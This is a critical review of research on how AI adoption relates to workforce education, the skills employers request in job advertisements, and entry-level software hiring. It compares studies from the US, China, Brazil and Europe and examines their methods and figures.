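Companies with more educated staff in 2010 later invested more in AI. Where the share of staff with doctorates was 10 percentage points higher, the AI share later grew by an extra 0.18 standard deviations. For STEM degrees, the figure was 0.13. One reason is that companies whose employees had studied at universities strong in AI research found it easier to attract AI graduates. The number of managers a company had in 2010 made no significant difference.

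If firms with more educated workforces are more likely to adopt AI, then adopters will have more educated workforces even if AI changes nothing. Comparing changes in education instead of levels solves part of this selection problem, because it removes constant differences between firms. A firm with 70% graduates throughout and one with 30% throughout both show a change of zero.

The comparison does not remove differences in companies' existing trends. If companies that were already raising their share of graduates were also more likely to hire AI specialists, AI would look responsible for a change that was happening anyway. The researchers tried to deal with this by controlling for each company's sales, cash, research spending and size in 2010, as well as for wages and education in the places where it operated. The controls hardly changed the estimated fall in the share of staff without a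 degree, which was 6.8 points before adding them and 7.3 after. This makes it somewhat less likely that factors similar to the controls explain the result. But the controls did not include the education of the company's own staff in 2010 or how quickly it had been changing before then.

The study also measures both changes over the same eight years, so it can't show which came first. A carmaker that decides to put more software in its cars will hire AI specialists and other engineers at the same time. The evidence supports only an association, which is how Babina and colleagues mostly describe their results.

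Even if AI caused these companies to hire more graduates, total demand for graduates may not have risen. Across all the listed companies in the data, the share of workers with master's degrees or doctorates barely changed. The researchers infer that highly educated workers moved from companies that weren't investing in AI to companies that were.

### Chinese companies and less educated workers

*Is College Education Less Necessary with AI?* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the opposite in more than 1,300 listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018: as companies used more AI, they employed more people without college degrees and fewer with them. The researchers call this "technology-enabled deskilling": AI takes over the part of a job that needs education, and people with less education can do the rest. Their example is a taxi driver who no longer has to know the city because he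 can use a navigation app.

*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Firm Labor Structure*, an earlier conference paper by the same team, measured AI by how often 45 terms appeared in a company's annual report, relative to its industry's average for that year, and compared each company with itself over time. Its estimates imply that when this measure rises by one standard deviation, a company has about 5% more workers without a bachelor's degree and 6% fewer with a bachelor's or master's. In a roughly typical company in the sample, with 1,300 workers without a degree and 230 with one, the graduate share would fall from 15.0% to 13.7%.

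In the full sample, only the increase among less educated workers was statistically significant, and it was larger in services than in manufacturing. The fall among graduates was significant only in manufacturing, and only at the 10% level. The conference paper describes its findings as associations, while the published article adds an analysis that it describes as causal.

The measure of AI is weak because its 45 terms include "cloud computing", "Internet of Things" and "emerging technology", which a company can mention to impress investors without using any AI. The sample is also limited, with an average of just over three years of data per company.

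The two teams also define more and less educated workers differently. Babina and colleagues count a two-year associate degree as a college degree, while Xue and colleagues put everyone without a bachelor's degree in the less educated group. If a company replaced school leavers with people who had two-year qualifications, its workforce would look more educated only under Babina and colleagues' definition.

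Other Chinese research conflicts with this result. *Does artificial intelligence affect the pattern of skill demand?* (Xie, Ding and colleagues, 2021) compared Chinese manufacturers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, between 2011 and 2017. Adoption reduced the relative demand for low-skilled workers twice as much as it raised the relative demand for high-skilled ones. *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (Cheng, 2025) found that listed Chinese companies hired more managers, professionals and technicians as they digitalised, though digitalisation covers far more than AI.

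### Offices and factories in Brazil

The strongest attempt to separate cause from effect is De Souza's working paper on Brazil, *AI in the Office and the Factory* (2025, revised 2026). It uses a government registry in which nearly all Brazilian software developers record their programs to prove ownership. Each entry describes what the program does, and an examiner checks it. Developers designed AI programs for production, such as farming and manufacturing, about as often as for management.

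The study compares occupations rather than firms, because specialist companies write 81% of Brazil's software and license it to many customers. It measures an occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its official task descriptions match descriptions of AI programs, giving more weight to more valuable programs.

Exposure alone can't show cause and effect, since developers may write AI for occupations that are already growing or shrinking. De Souza looked for something that made AI cheaper to develop for some occupations than for others but had nothing to do with Brazilian employers. Programmers work faster in a language with many worked examples online. The statistics language R has many AI examples, while COBOL, an old language many banks still use, has few. AI for statistical work therefore became cheap to develop before AI for bank tellers did. The study uses the growth of online discussion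 about AI in each programming language to predict which Brazilian occupations would become more exposed.

Several checks support this method. Predicted exposure had no clear relationship with employment between 2003 and 2010, before most of the AI programs existed. Discussions in Russian and Japanese, which few Brazilian programmers can read, did not predict AI development in Brazil. But a simple comparison of more and less exposed occupations shows almost no difference in employment, so the findings depend heavily on the method being right.

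A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised employment in an occupation by about 2.2%. The employment gains were concentrated among people aged 20 to 39 and people who had not finished high school. Employment rose by about 3.4% in production occupations and fell by about 2.6% in administrative ones, although the paper's introduction gives both figures as around 5%. Employment changed little among managers and highly skilled professionals.

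One of the registered programs, iMachine, shows how this could happen. De Souza describes how it reads sensors on factory equipment, predicts breakdowns and helps people operate the machines. Machines that run for more of the day need more operators, and with the program's help the operators need less training. The program also plans maintenance and tracks stock, which used to be office work.

The effect on education is small, however. Average schooling within an occupation fell by about 0.2%, or 0.02 of a year for someone with 11 years of school. AI seems to have opened some jobs to less educated people without changing the typical worker much.

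### US firms that pay for generative AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 US firms and identified AI adopters from payment records instead of résumés or annual reports. The records come from Ramp, which handles corporate card payments and bills. The researchers linked them to workforce data that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. The study counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

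The "high-intensity" adopters, the third that spent the most per employee, averaged about $34 per employee a month, compared with $3 for the rest. Over the two years after adoption, their headcount grew by 10.2% and their entry-level headcount by 12.0%, relative to similar firms that adopted later. Low-intensity adopters showed no significant change in either.

The researchers also measured education, although it isn't among their main results. At high-intensity adopters, the number of employees with a bachelor's degree rose by 10.3%, almost exactly as much as total headcount, so their share of the workforce barely changed. The estimated change in share is a rise of 0.4 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 1.5. At low-intensity adopters, the share with a bachelor's degree rose by 0.8 points and the share with an MBA by 0.2, and both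 increases were statistically significant. The shift towards graduates is therefore clearer at the firms that used AI less intensively, which is not what one would expect if AI were driving it.

Before they bought any AI, adopters already paid higher salaries, employed more engineers and were growing faster than firms that never adopted, and 34% of them had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of the others. Comparing early adopters with later ones removes much of this difference, but a start-up that has just raised money may still buy AI and hire staff in the same few months. High-intensity adopters had 27 employees on average, so they were spending roughly $900 a month on AI, and 10% growth means about three extra people. New funding could plausibly pay for both. Headcount at these firms also differed significantly from the comparison group in three of the 11 months tested before adoption,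 whereas chance alone would produce about one at most.

Two of the three authors work for Ramp, which processes payments for AI and so has a commercial interest in AI spending. The third works for Revelio Labs. Their paper advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. This advice goes well beyond the evidence, since the growth was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies.

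### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure quite different things under the name of AI.

| Study | Kind of AI | Does it count AI bought from a supplier? | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Mostly machine learning | Only if the firm also employs AI specialists | 2010–2018 |
| Xue and colleagues | Anything the annual report mentions | If the report mentions it | 2007–2018 |
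| De Souza | 99% predictive, 1% generative | Yes | 2003–2024 |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Mostly generative | Yes, and no other kind | 2021–2026 |

A measure based on AI specialists mostly identifies firms that build their own AI, which need more engineers and data scientists than firms that buy a finished product. The people who write the software can also raise average education in the results of the US study of listed companies, but not in those of the Brazilian study, which leaves IT workers out of its sample.

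The effect of AI also depends on which part of the firm uses it. De Souza repeated the Brazilian analysis for the same workers and years, using four standard exposure scores from other researchers. The estimated effect on employment changed from positive to negative, though it was close to zero for one score. The standard scores give too much weight to office work, where AI replaced people, and too little to production, where it created jobs. De Souza cites a French study by Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025), as evidence that AI's effects depend on its use, and groups it with research that covers production and finds more positive effects on employment. These findings are about the number of jobs and don't show whether the workers' education changed.

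Differences between countries probably contribute as well. More than 60% of the workers in the US résumé data had some kind of degree, while only about 15% of staff at a typical company in the Chinese sample had a bachelor's or higher. Where most employees have little formal education, a company that grows for any reason is likely to hire more people like them. But country can't be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues disagree with Xue and colleagues about manufacturers in the same country over much of the same period.

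The results for firms and for occupations can also both be true. For example, a manufacturer might have 100 machine operators without degrees and 20 engineers with degrees. It hires 10 more engineers with degrees to build a maintenance system, which makes the machines easier to run. It then fills operator jobs with people who did not finish high school. The share of its workers with degrees rises from 17% to 23%, while the average education of its operators falls.

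The main limit on applying these findings to current AI is the period they cover. The US and Chinese studies of listed companies end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The Brazilian data run to 2024, but generative AI makes up only 1% of the registered AI programs, and developers aimed 81% of those generative programs at management. De Souza's separate estimates for generative AI show that it reduced employment and raised the average age and experience of the remaining workers, the reverse of the overall result. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the gains for less educated workers in Brazil came from an older kind of AI.

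## Which skills do employers ask for more, and which less, as AI spreads?

US job advertisements now describe slightly less work that generative AI could speed up than they did before ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues put the average advertisement's exposure at 0.404 before generative AI spread and 0.389 afterwards. The fall is as large as if 15 in every 100 advertisements, each listing ten equally weighted tasks, had replaced one directly exposed task, such as drafting reports, with one that AI can't speed up.

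If a job advertisement no longer lists drafting tasks, the job may be harder or easier than before, depending on how much expertise the remaining tasks take. A job's exposure to AI also doesn't show which skills employers want. But changes in exposure can help distinguish employers who are advertising different jobs from those who are changing the tasks within the same jobs.

### Different jobs or different tasks

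Lightcast collected more than 188 million US job advertisements between January 2021 and June 2025. Grading them all would have taken too much computing power, so Wang and colleagues graded a random 5% from each combination of occupation, industry and seniority, 9.37 million in total. They compared each quarter with 2021 and split the change in exposure into "hiring reallocation" (a different mix of jobs), "job redesign" (different tasks in the same kind of job) and the interaction between the two.

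Until mid-2023, firms were mostly shifting towards jobs more exposed to AI. From the third quarter of that year, they shifted away from these jobs, and the tasks within each kind of job also became less exposed.

| Advertisements | Hiring reallocation | Job redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
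| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

"Intermediate" covers every advertisement without clear junior or senior wording, which is 87% of the sample.

The percentages in the table show how large the parts are compared with one another. Wang and colleagues describe the 52% and 39.5% as shares of the fall in exposure, but they calculated them by adding up the size of each part in every quarter, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. Suppose reallocation lowers exposure by 6 points, redesign lowers it by 5 and the interaction raises it by 1. Exposure falls by 10 points, so reallocation accounts for 60% of the fall and redesign for 50%, with the interaction offsetting 10%. Their method would give 50%, 42% and 8%.

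Much of the reallocation may have had causes other than AI. For example, the share of job advertisements that were for remote work fell from 6.1% to 5.1%, which lowered average exposure to AI because remote jobs tend to be highly exposed. Some of that fall could be due to employers wanting staff back in the office.

Job redesign is better evidence of an effect of AI than reallocation is. Higher interest rates might lead a bank to hire fewer analysts, but they are a less obvious reason to remove report-writing from an analyst's job. When Wang and colleagues looked only at changes within each sector, reallocation shrank, while the size and timing of redesign stayed about the same. They don't claim that AI caused the redesign. An employer might also stop mentioning a task in job ads because staff now do it quickly with a chatbot, even though it remains part of the job.

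### What European employers ask for

Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026) studied the skills requested in 75 million job advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between September 2018 and December 2023. They wrote *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* as a policy brief for LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg. They weighted the advertisements to match official data on hiring, which should reduce the usual bias towards office jobs. They used a language model to extract the skills and a separate classifier to sort them into groups.

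| Skill group and example | Average share of advertisements | Growth in demand, 2018–2023 | Approximate rise in percentage points | Estimated yearly effect of AI within an occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI (machine learning) | 2% | 29% | 0.5 | +13.2% |
| Prediction (sales forecasting) | 4% | 21% | 0.8 | +8.6% |
| Judgement (assessing impact) | 28% | 17% | 4 | No clear change |
| Data (SQL) | 28% | 16% | 4 | +2.5% |
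| Decision-making (setting priorities) | 59% | 13% | 7 | No clear change |
| Leadership (motivating teams) | 35% | 10% | 3 | No clear change |
| Social (communication, teamwork) | 87% | 8% | 7 | −2.5% |

The fourth column is a rough calculation from the two before it. Demand for AI skills grew fastest in percentage terms, but it started so low that only about one more advertisement in 200 asked for them. The increases for social skills and decision-making were each about 14 times as large. Employers asked for each of the seven skill groups more often, and the average number of groups per advertisement rose by 7.3%.

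This growth could have happened without AI, so Feimi and colleagues also estimated AI's effect, shown in the last column. They compared advertisements within the same detailed occupation as AI got better at the abilities that the occupation uses. Hiring can influence the kinds of AI that developers work on, so they based their measure of AI's progress on earlier computer science research.

By this estimate, AI raises demand for AI, prediction and data skills, and lowers demand for social skills. It has no clear effect on demand for judgement by itself, so AI may not be the reason that demand grew by 17%. But employers increasingly asked for judgement, decision-making or leadership in the same advertisements as AI, prediction or data skills. Feimi and colleagues conclude that firms want people who can use analytical tools and decide what to do with the results.

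The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. An effect of 13.2% a year adds up to about 66% over five years, more than twice the growth that occurred. The estimates also imply that demand for social skills should have fallen by about 12%, but it rose by 8%. Either something else pushed demand strongly the other way, or the estimates are too large. The measure also reflects what AI could do rather than whether employers were using it, and only the last 13 months of the data come after ChatGPT's release.

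### Teamwork and customer service

Feimi and colleagues estimate that employers ask for social skills less, while Mäkelä and colleagues find that employers ask for teamwork, resilience and analytical thinking more often in AI jobs than in others. These findings can both be true because Mäkelä and colleagues compared AI jobs with other jobs, while Feimi and colleagues followed whole occupations, in which AI jobs are usually a small minority. For example, a bank could ask for teamwork when hiring its few machine-learning engineers but mention it less often than before in its other job ads.

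Mäkelä and colleagues also looked for effects on jobs that don't require AI skills, using about 30 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Where AI jobs were more common in a company, industry or region, employers asked for skills such as teamwork and analytical thinking more often in their other jobs too. In the United States, these employers also asked less often for skills that the researchers expected AI to replace, including report writing, language skills, customer service and office administration.

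The second trend doesn't hold in all the countries, although the abstract says it does. In the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, employers surrounded by more AI jobs asked for the replaceable skills about as often as other employers did, or more often.

Even the US result may have little to do with AI. It comes largely from customer service, which appears in about a quarter of the US advertisements. Software companies have many AI jobs and few shop assistants, so they would mention customer service less often than supermarkets even if AI replaced no one. The researchers acknowledge that their company-level results may only reflect differences between companies.

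### An older result from the OECD

Research on the years before ChatGPT found that demand for some office skills was weakening. OECD's *How is AI changing the way workers perform their jobs* summarises a working paper, *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market* (Green, 2024), that used job advertisements from ten countries. To study people who might use AI rather than build it, Green left out advertisements that asked for AI skills.

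The OECD gives the example of sales agents at an insurance company who used to check random customer files for problems. After the company introduced an AI tool that predicted which customers were likely to complain, the agents got a list of accounts to deal with. They then spent less time analysing files and more time talking to customers.

The share of job advertisements asking for management, business, digital or cognitive skills fell by just over 3 percentage points in workplaces more exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. "Management" includes budgeting, and "business" includes clerical work and customer service. The average workplace posted about 20 advertisements, so the change amounts to less than one advertisement at the average workplace.

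Comparing occupations instead, Green found that demand for management and business skills grew by about 8% in occupations highly exposed to AI, and demand for digital skills by about 15%. Demand for these skills also grew in less exposed occupations, so the general spread of computers may explain much of the growth.

The two results are compatible because the fall is relative to less exposed workplaces. Suppose the share of advertisements asking for digital skills rises from 40% to 50% in less exposed workplaces and from 60% to 67% in more exposed ones. Demand has grown in both, but by 3 percentage points less in the more exposed workplaces.

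The OECD measured the fall from 2012–13 to 2021–22 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, but only from 2018–19 to 2021–22 in the other seven countries. Its description of the fall as happening "over the past decade" is therefore true only of the first three. Some of the workplaces most exposed to AI may not have used it at all.

### Longer skill lists at Chinese companies

*Artificial Intelligence and Skills* covers 14 million job advertisements from publicly listed Chinese companies between 2018 and 2022. It measures AI by the number of AI patents a company had applied for, giving older patents less weight. It estimates that one additional patent goes with 0.02% more skills in a company's advertisements. An increase of one standard deviation, about 150 patents, goes with roughly 3% more.

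Chen, Sun and Yuan divided these skills into those that the occupation's standard description already implied in 2018 and those it did not. Both kinds increased by similar amounts.

Researchers argue that AI helps companies understand and describe what they need. An advertisement that asks for "proficiency in relevant software for data analysis" may seek the same person as one that names Python and R, but a keyword search would find more skills in the second. The researchers reduced this problem by matching the meaning of each sentence to a standard list of 13,939 skills, but an employer with a clearer idea of the job may still list requirements that it used to leave unstated.

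Two findings support this explanation. As companies gained AI patents, they described the same occupation more consistently from one advertisement to the next. They also used fewer vague phrases, such as "familiar with" or "some knowledge of".

The work itself may also have been changing. Companies with more AI patents were more likely to ask for skills that were missing from an occupation's official description in 2018 but had been added by 2022. The researchers believe AI helped these companies spot new needs early, but companies that invent AI may just do newer kinds of work.

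It isn't certain that individual advertisements listed more skills, because the study adds up the skills in all of a company's advertisements for an occupation in a given year. If a company posts 11 advertisements instead of ten, and each lists ten skills, its total rises by 10% even though no advertisement lists more skills than before. The researchers controlled for the average length of the text, but the controls they list don't include the number of advertisements.

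The evidence that AI caused the increase also has a gap. It relies on some patent examiners approving more applications than others, so that companies assigned to lenient examiners should get more AI patents by luck. But the study counts applications, including those that examiners never approved, and it is unclear why a lenient examiner would increase that number.

### When AI writes the advertisement

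Employers can also use AI to write job advertisements, which may change the skills listed even if the job and the employer's understanding of it stay the same. In a large experiment on an online labour market, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton offered AI-written first drafts to randomly chosen employers. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job. About three-quarters of them used the AI, and most of those accepted the draft unedited, according to MIT's Sloan business school.

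The resulting advertisements were more generic and less informative, the opposite of what the Chinese study found. This is probably because the AI in this experiment only produced text and had no records of the employer's projects or staff to help it work out what the job needed. Jobs advertised with its help were also 15% less likely to lead to a hire, partly because easier writing encouraged employers with little interest in hiring to post anyway.

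At first, few employers on larger job sites seem to have used AI this way. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that AI had written or modified about 3% of the text in LinkedIn job advertisements after ChatGPT's release. This figure is very approximate, because the method's error was up to about 3 percentage points in tests on other kinds of text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports shares of nearly 10% in engineering and sales, with the highest use at recently founded companies. The shares are probably much higher now.

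Research on skills could be distorted even if AI writes only 10% of job advertisements. Suppose that advertisements written by people list 14 skills and those written by AI list 19. The average would then rise by half a skill, or 3.6%, which is more than the 2.4% increase in other skills that Gulati and colleagues found in jobs that mention generative AI. The five-skill difference is invented, and AI could also make lists shorter. But small changes in skill lists are weak evidence of changes in jobs unless researchers know whether people or AI wrote the advertisements.

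AI-written drafts could change which skills advertisements list, too. A chatbot that adds "strong communication skills" to every draft would make demand for social skills appear to grow. Such additions could also affect the results of Wang and colleagues, who extracted tasks from the text of each advertisement. If the drafts add stock phrases about greeting visitors or attending meetings, which AI can't do for people, the job would seem less exposed to AI and the change would count as job redesign.

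AI-written drafts can't explain most of the growth in Europe or any of the OECD's comparison before late 2022, but they are a much more serious problem for studies of the past few years.

### Harder jobs or better descriptions

Researchers could learn whether longer skill lists reflect harder jobs by combining advertisements with other records from the same firms.

| Evidence | If the job has become harder | If only the description has changed |
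|---|---|---|
| Tasks of people already in the job | Change | Stay the same |
| Pay for the same job | Tends to rise | Stays the same |
| People hired | Have more of the listed skills than earlier recruits | Resemble earlier recruits |
| Timing | Lists grow after the firm reorganises its work | Lists grow after the firm changes how it writes advertisements |

No single row would be conclusive. Pay can take years to adjust, and a clearer advertisement may attract better applicants even if the job hasn't changed. The tasks of existing staff are probably the best test, because they don't depend on how the employer words the advertisement or who applies.

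Researchers could test directly how using AI to write job advertisements changes the skills they list. They could ask managers to describe a vacancy in their own words, then have AI draft an advertisement for the same vacancy. Any difference in the skills listed would come from the writing, since the job is identical. Researchers could then subtract this difference from the change they see in real advertisements, if they knew how many employers used AI to write them.

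Mäkelä and colleagues found that AI jobs asking for resilience offered about 5% more pay than those that didn't, but they could not detect any extra pay for the other skills expected to be useful alongside AI, including teamwork and analytical thinking. Employers can easily add "team player" to an advertisement, so some of these requirements may mean little. However, the study compares different AI jobs, so it doesn't show what happens to pay when an employer asks for more skills in the same job.

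A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Wang and colleagues, linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of individual workers. Workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles, but workers' earnings and hours did not change. This suggests that work can change without pay changing, at least at first. Researchers would need to add the same workplaces' job advertisements to those records to find out whether the skills employers ask for also change.

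## Does AI raise the bar for entry-level jobs?

US employers advertise fewer junior software jobs for every senior one than they did before ChatGPT, and the experience they ask for has risen by about four months on average. AI is a plausible cause, because it can write the short, routine code that firms used to give beginners. But technology hiring slumped at almost the same time, and employers also ask for more when they have plenty of applicants. Evidence on other entry-level jobs is weaker.

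### Junior and senior software jobs

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) uses Lightcast data to compare US advertisements for software developers in the 12 months before ChatGPT's release with those in the 12 months after. It counts a job as junior if the advertisement asked for three years of experience or less, and senior if it asked for four or more. The main analysis leaves out advertisements that gave no number of years, which made up more than a third of advertisements for software jobs.

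The researchers counted the advertisements for each experience level, job title, metropolitan area and month. They then estimated

$$\ln(\text{advertisements}) = \alpha + \delta\,\text{junior} + \theta\,(\text{after} \times \text{junior}) + \text{month} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon.$$

The variable "junior" equals 1 for junior jobs, and "after" equals 1 from November 2022. The coefficient $\theta$ measures the change in junior advertisements relative to senior ones. Its estimate is −0.151, which means that junior advertisements fell by 14% relative to senior ones ($e^{-0.151} \approx 0.86$). Controlling for local population, firm size and industry barely changed the result.

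A 14% fall in junior job advertisements relative to senior ones can be a small part of the total loss. Suppose a city has 100 junior advertisements, and a slump cuts senior advertisements by 40%. If junior advertisements fell at the same rate, 60 would remain. A further relative fall of 14% would leave about 52. The slump would account for 40 of the 48 lost junior advertisements, and the shift from junior to senior jobs for the other eight.

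### More experience for the same job title

Among job advertisements that gave a number of years, the average experience requested rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Westby and colleagues split this increase by job title, using the same method as the between- and within-occupation split described earlier. Changes within titles added about 0.35 years and the changing mix of titles only 0.01. They conclude that employers now ask for more experience for the same jobs.

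But the mix of jobs can also change within a single job title, as it can within a broad occupation group. Suppose a firm has two advertisements for a "software engineer", one asking for two years of experience and one for seven. If it withdraws the first, the average experience required for that title rises from 4.5 years to seven, although neither job's requirements have changed. The rise in required experience may therefore just reflect the fall in junior advertisements.

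The paper's own figures suggest that most of it is. Junior jobs made up 29% of the advertisements that gave a number of years in October 2022, and 22% a year later. If junior jobs asked for two years on average, senior jobs must have asked for about 6.64 to produce an overall average of 5.30. Keeping both of those averages fixed and changing only the shares gives

$$0.222 \times 2 + 0.778 \times 6.64 = 5.61 \text{ years},$$

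which is about nine-tenths of the increase. The two-year figure is an assumption, but the calculation shows that average experience could have risen this much without any employer rewriting an advertisement.

Some employers may also have kept their junior jobs but stopped stating how many years of experience they required. Between the same two months, junior jobs fell from 20.2% to 14.5% of software advertisements, while advertisements that gave no number of years rose from 30.2% to 34.6%. Senior jobs gained only 1.3 points. However, this explanation is uncertain because, in the paper's estimates for the full 12 months before and after, the share that gave no number fell by 1.5 points. Employers in general were stating experience less often. Maurer (2024), in *Experience and Education Requirements in Job Postings Decline*, reports that the share of US advertisements on Indeed that gave a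 number of years fell from 40% in April 2022 to 30% in April 2024.

Westby and colleagues tried to deal with this by training a statistical model to classify each advertisement without a number as junior or senior. The model was right 74% of the time in tests, and including its predictions left the shift towards senior jobs about as large. But its inputs included the month and year of the advertisement, so it could have learned that later advertisements were more often senior. Its predictions would then show some of the shift even if the advertisements without a number had not changed.

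It is also unclear how many of the lost junior jobs were open to beginners. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025) found that 37% of tech advertisements asked for at least five years of experience in the second quarter of 2022 and 42% did three years later, while the share asking for two to four years fell. Westby and colleagues group jobs that ask for three years with jobs that ask for none, so some of the decline they found may have affected people with a little experience rather than new graduates.

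### Skills in the remaining junior jobs

To see which skills became more associated with junior jobs, the researchers took the 100 most common skills in software advertisements. For each skill, they fitted a straight line to the monthly figures from October 2021 to October 2022 and extended it to predict the figure for November 2023. The table shows the actual and predicted figures for the five skills furthest above their predictions and the five furthest below.

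| Skill | Actual junior share | Predicted junior share | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 20.9% | 0% | +20.9 |
| Problem solving | 16.7% | 13.1% | +3.6 |
| Programming languages | 19.0% | 16.8% | +2.2 |
| Attention to detail | 25.2% | 23.2% | +2.0 |
| Computer engineering | 23.7% | 21.9% | +1.8 |
| Artificial intelligence | 14.3% | 27.8% | −13.5 |
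| Business process | 14.9% | 28.6% | −13.7 |
| .NET Framework | 11.1% | 25.3% | −14.1 |
| Machine learning | 16.8% | 33.5% | −16.7 |
| Operations | 14.1% | 31.0% | −16.9 |

The paper describes these shares in two incompatible ways. According to the note under its table, 20.85% of junior advertisements listed interpersonal communication. According to its description of the method, 20.85% of the advertisements that listed interpersonal communication were junior. The second reading is more likely, because all ten figures are fairly close to the share of junior jobs among all software advertisements.

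If so, the table doesn't show that advertisements for junior jobs mention problem solving more often than before. Suppose 20 junior and 100 senior advertisements mention it, which makes the junior share 17%. If 20 of the senior ones stop mentioning it, the junior share rises to 20%, although the number of junior ones is still 20.

The largest increase, in interpersonal communication, is mostly a product of the trend line. The junior share for this skill had been falling before ChatGPT, and extending that fall for another year gives a prediction of zero, but junior jobs were unlikely to stop requiring communication altogether. Without this skill, the largest increase is 3.6 points, and two of the four remaining skills are technical. This is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that junior work shifted towards communication, problem solving and attention to detail.

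The decline for AI skills is better supported, because it also appears in simple counts. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of junior software advertisements that asked for at least one AI or machine-learning skill fell 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029. The paper gives 86.1%, which comes from dividing the drop by the later number instead of the earlier one. The same mistake turns a 9% fall for senior jobs, from 4,338 to 3,934, into 10.3%. The corrected figures still show a much larger fall for junior jobs.

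Westby and colleagues infer that AI skills did not broadly protect entry-level jobs. To know whether these skills helped at all, we would need to compare junior jobs that require them with junior jobs that don't. If the number of junior jobs that don't require AI skills fell by 60%, a 46% fall in those that do would look like partial protection.

### When applicants are plentiful

An Indeed economist told Maurer that employers ask for experience partly to screen applicants and save on training. As with degrees, they can ask for more experience when many people apply. A firm with ten applicants for a job may have to take someone with one year of experience, while a firm with 500 can insist on five years and still have several candidates to choose from.

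Westby and colleagues cite studies by Hershbein and Kahn and by Modestino, Shoag and Ballance of earlier downturns (Modestino also co-wrote the software study). Employers raised their requirements within occupations when the labour market was weak, and requirements could fall when workers became scarce again.

The job market for software developers was very weak. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025), US tech job postings peaked in early 2022 at more than double their February 2020 level, and the hiring freeze that followed was in its third year by mid-2025. Employers could therefore be expected to raise their requirements even if ChatGPT had never come out.

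Comparing junior with senior jobs controls for anything that affects both equally, but not for a slump that makes employers cut junior jobs first. The researchers therefore made two further comparisons.

The first comparison was with other computing and mathematical jobs, which went through much the same slump. Relative to senior advertisements, junior ones fell by a further 11% to 13% in software, which is the study's best evidence of a change specific to software development. But junior advertisements in the other computing jobs also fell by about 14% relative to senior ones, so a large part of the shift was not specific to software. Together, the two estimates imply a relative fall of about 25% for software, which is hard to reconcile with the 14% in the main analysis.

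The slump was also deeper in software, where senior advertisements fell by roughly 9% to 11% more than in the other computing jobs. If employers become choosier as hiring weakens, one would expect a larger shift away from junior jobs in software even without AI. But many of the comparison jobs, such as data scientist, also involve writing code that ChatGPT can help with. AI could also have caused part of the decline in those jobs, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

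The second comparison was with mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but whose junior work is more hands-on. Job advertisements for junior mechanical engineers showed no clear change relative to those for senior ones. This makes it less likely that employers turned away from junior technical staff in general. It does little to separate the effects of AI from those of the tech slump, because mechanical engineers were probably less affected by both.

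The timing raises further doubts. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, yet the study counts all of November as "after" and finds a shift almost immediately. Few firms could have tested a chatbot and changed their hiring plans within weeks. The paper also mentions that junior software jobs began a general decline relative to senior ones in mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT.

Differences between industries don't show whether AI caused the shift either. The shift was large in the information sector and in professional services, which employ many developers. It was also large in retail and in hotels and restaurants, which had rapidly expanded their use of software during the pandemic and may simply have stopped expanding it. Larger firms shifted more than smaller ones (about 20% versus 13%). This fits the idea that big firms adopt AI sooner, but big technology firms may also have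 hired the most people during the boom.

AI could reduce junior hiring without doing entry-level work. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle laid off staff while spending billions on data centres. Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, suggests that companies may be spending less on labour because they are spending so much on AI equipment, but finds this effect hard to separate from that of AI doing entry-level tasks.

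If a surplus of applicants raised requirements, a strong recovery in tech hiring should lower them again. So far the recovery has favoured experienced workers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior-level job advertisements across all occupations rose by almost 15% in the year to May 2026, while entry-level and mid-level ones rose only slightly. In software development, 69.3% of advertisements were for senior positions in early 2026, the highest share of any occupation group. This is some evidence that the hiring slump isn't the only cause of higher requirements. But software advertisements were still 29% below their pre-pandemic level in April, according to Fortune, so employers could still be choosy.

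### Senior skills in entry-level jobs

PwC compared US entry-level job advertisements from 2019 and 2025 across occupations, not just in software. It defined entry-level jobs as those that ask for no more than two years of experience. In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the skills that were new to an occupation's entry-level advertisements in 2025 were "traditionally senior", such as mentorship, people management and strategic decision-making, compared with 7% in the least exposed quarter.

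PwC counted a skill as new if an occupation's entry-level advertisements mentioned it more than ten times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. It counted a skill as traditionally senior if, in 2019, advertisements for experienced workers mentioned it more than 50 times and entry-level advertisements no more than five times. Both definitions use the number of mentions rather than the share of advertisements, so a skill can count as new in a growing occupation even if employers want the same skills as before. For example, if one in every 2,500 advertisements mentions mentorship in both years, an occupation that grows from 10,000 entry-level advertisements to 40,000 goes from four mentions to 16, and mentorship counts as new.

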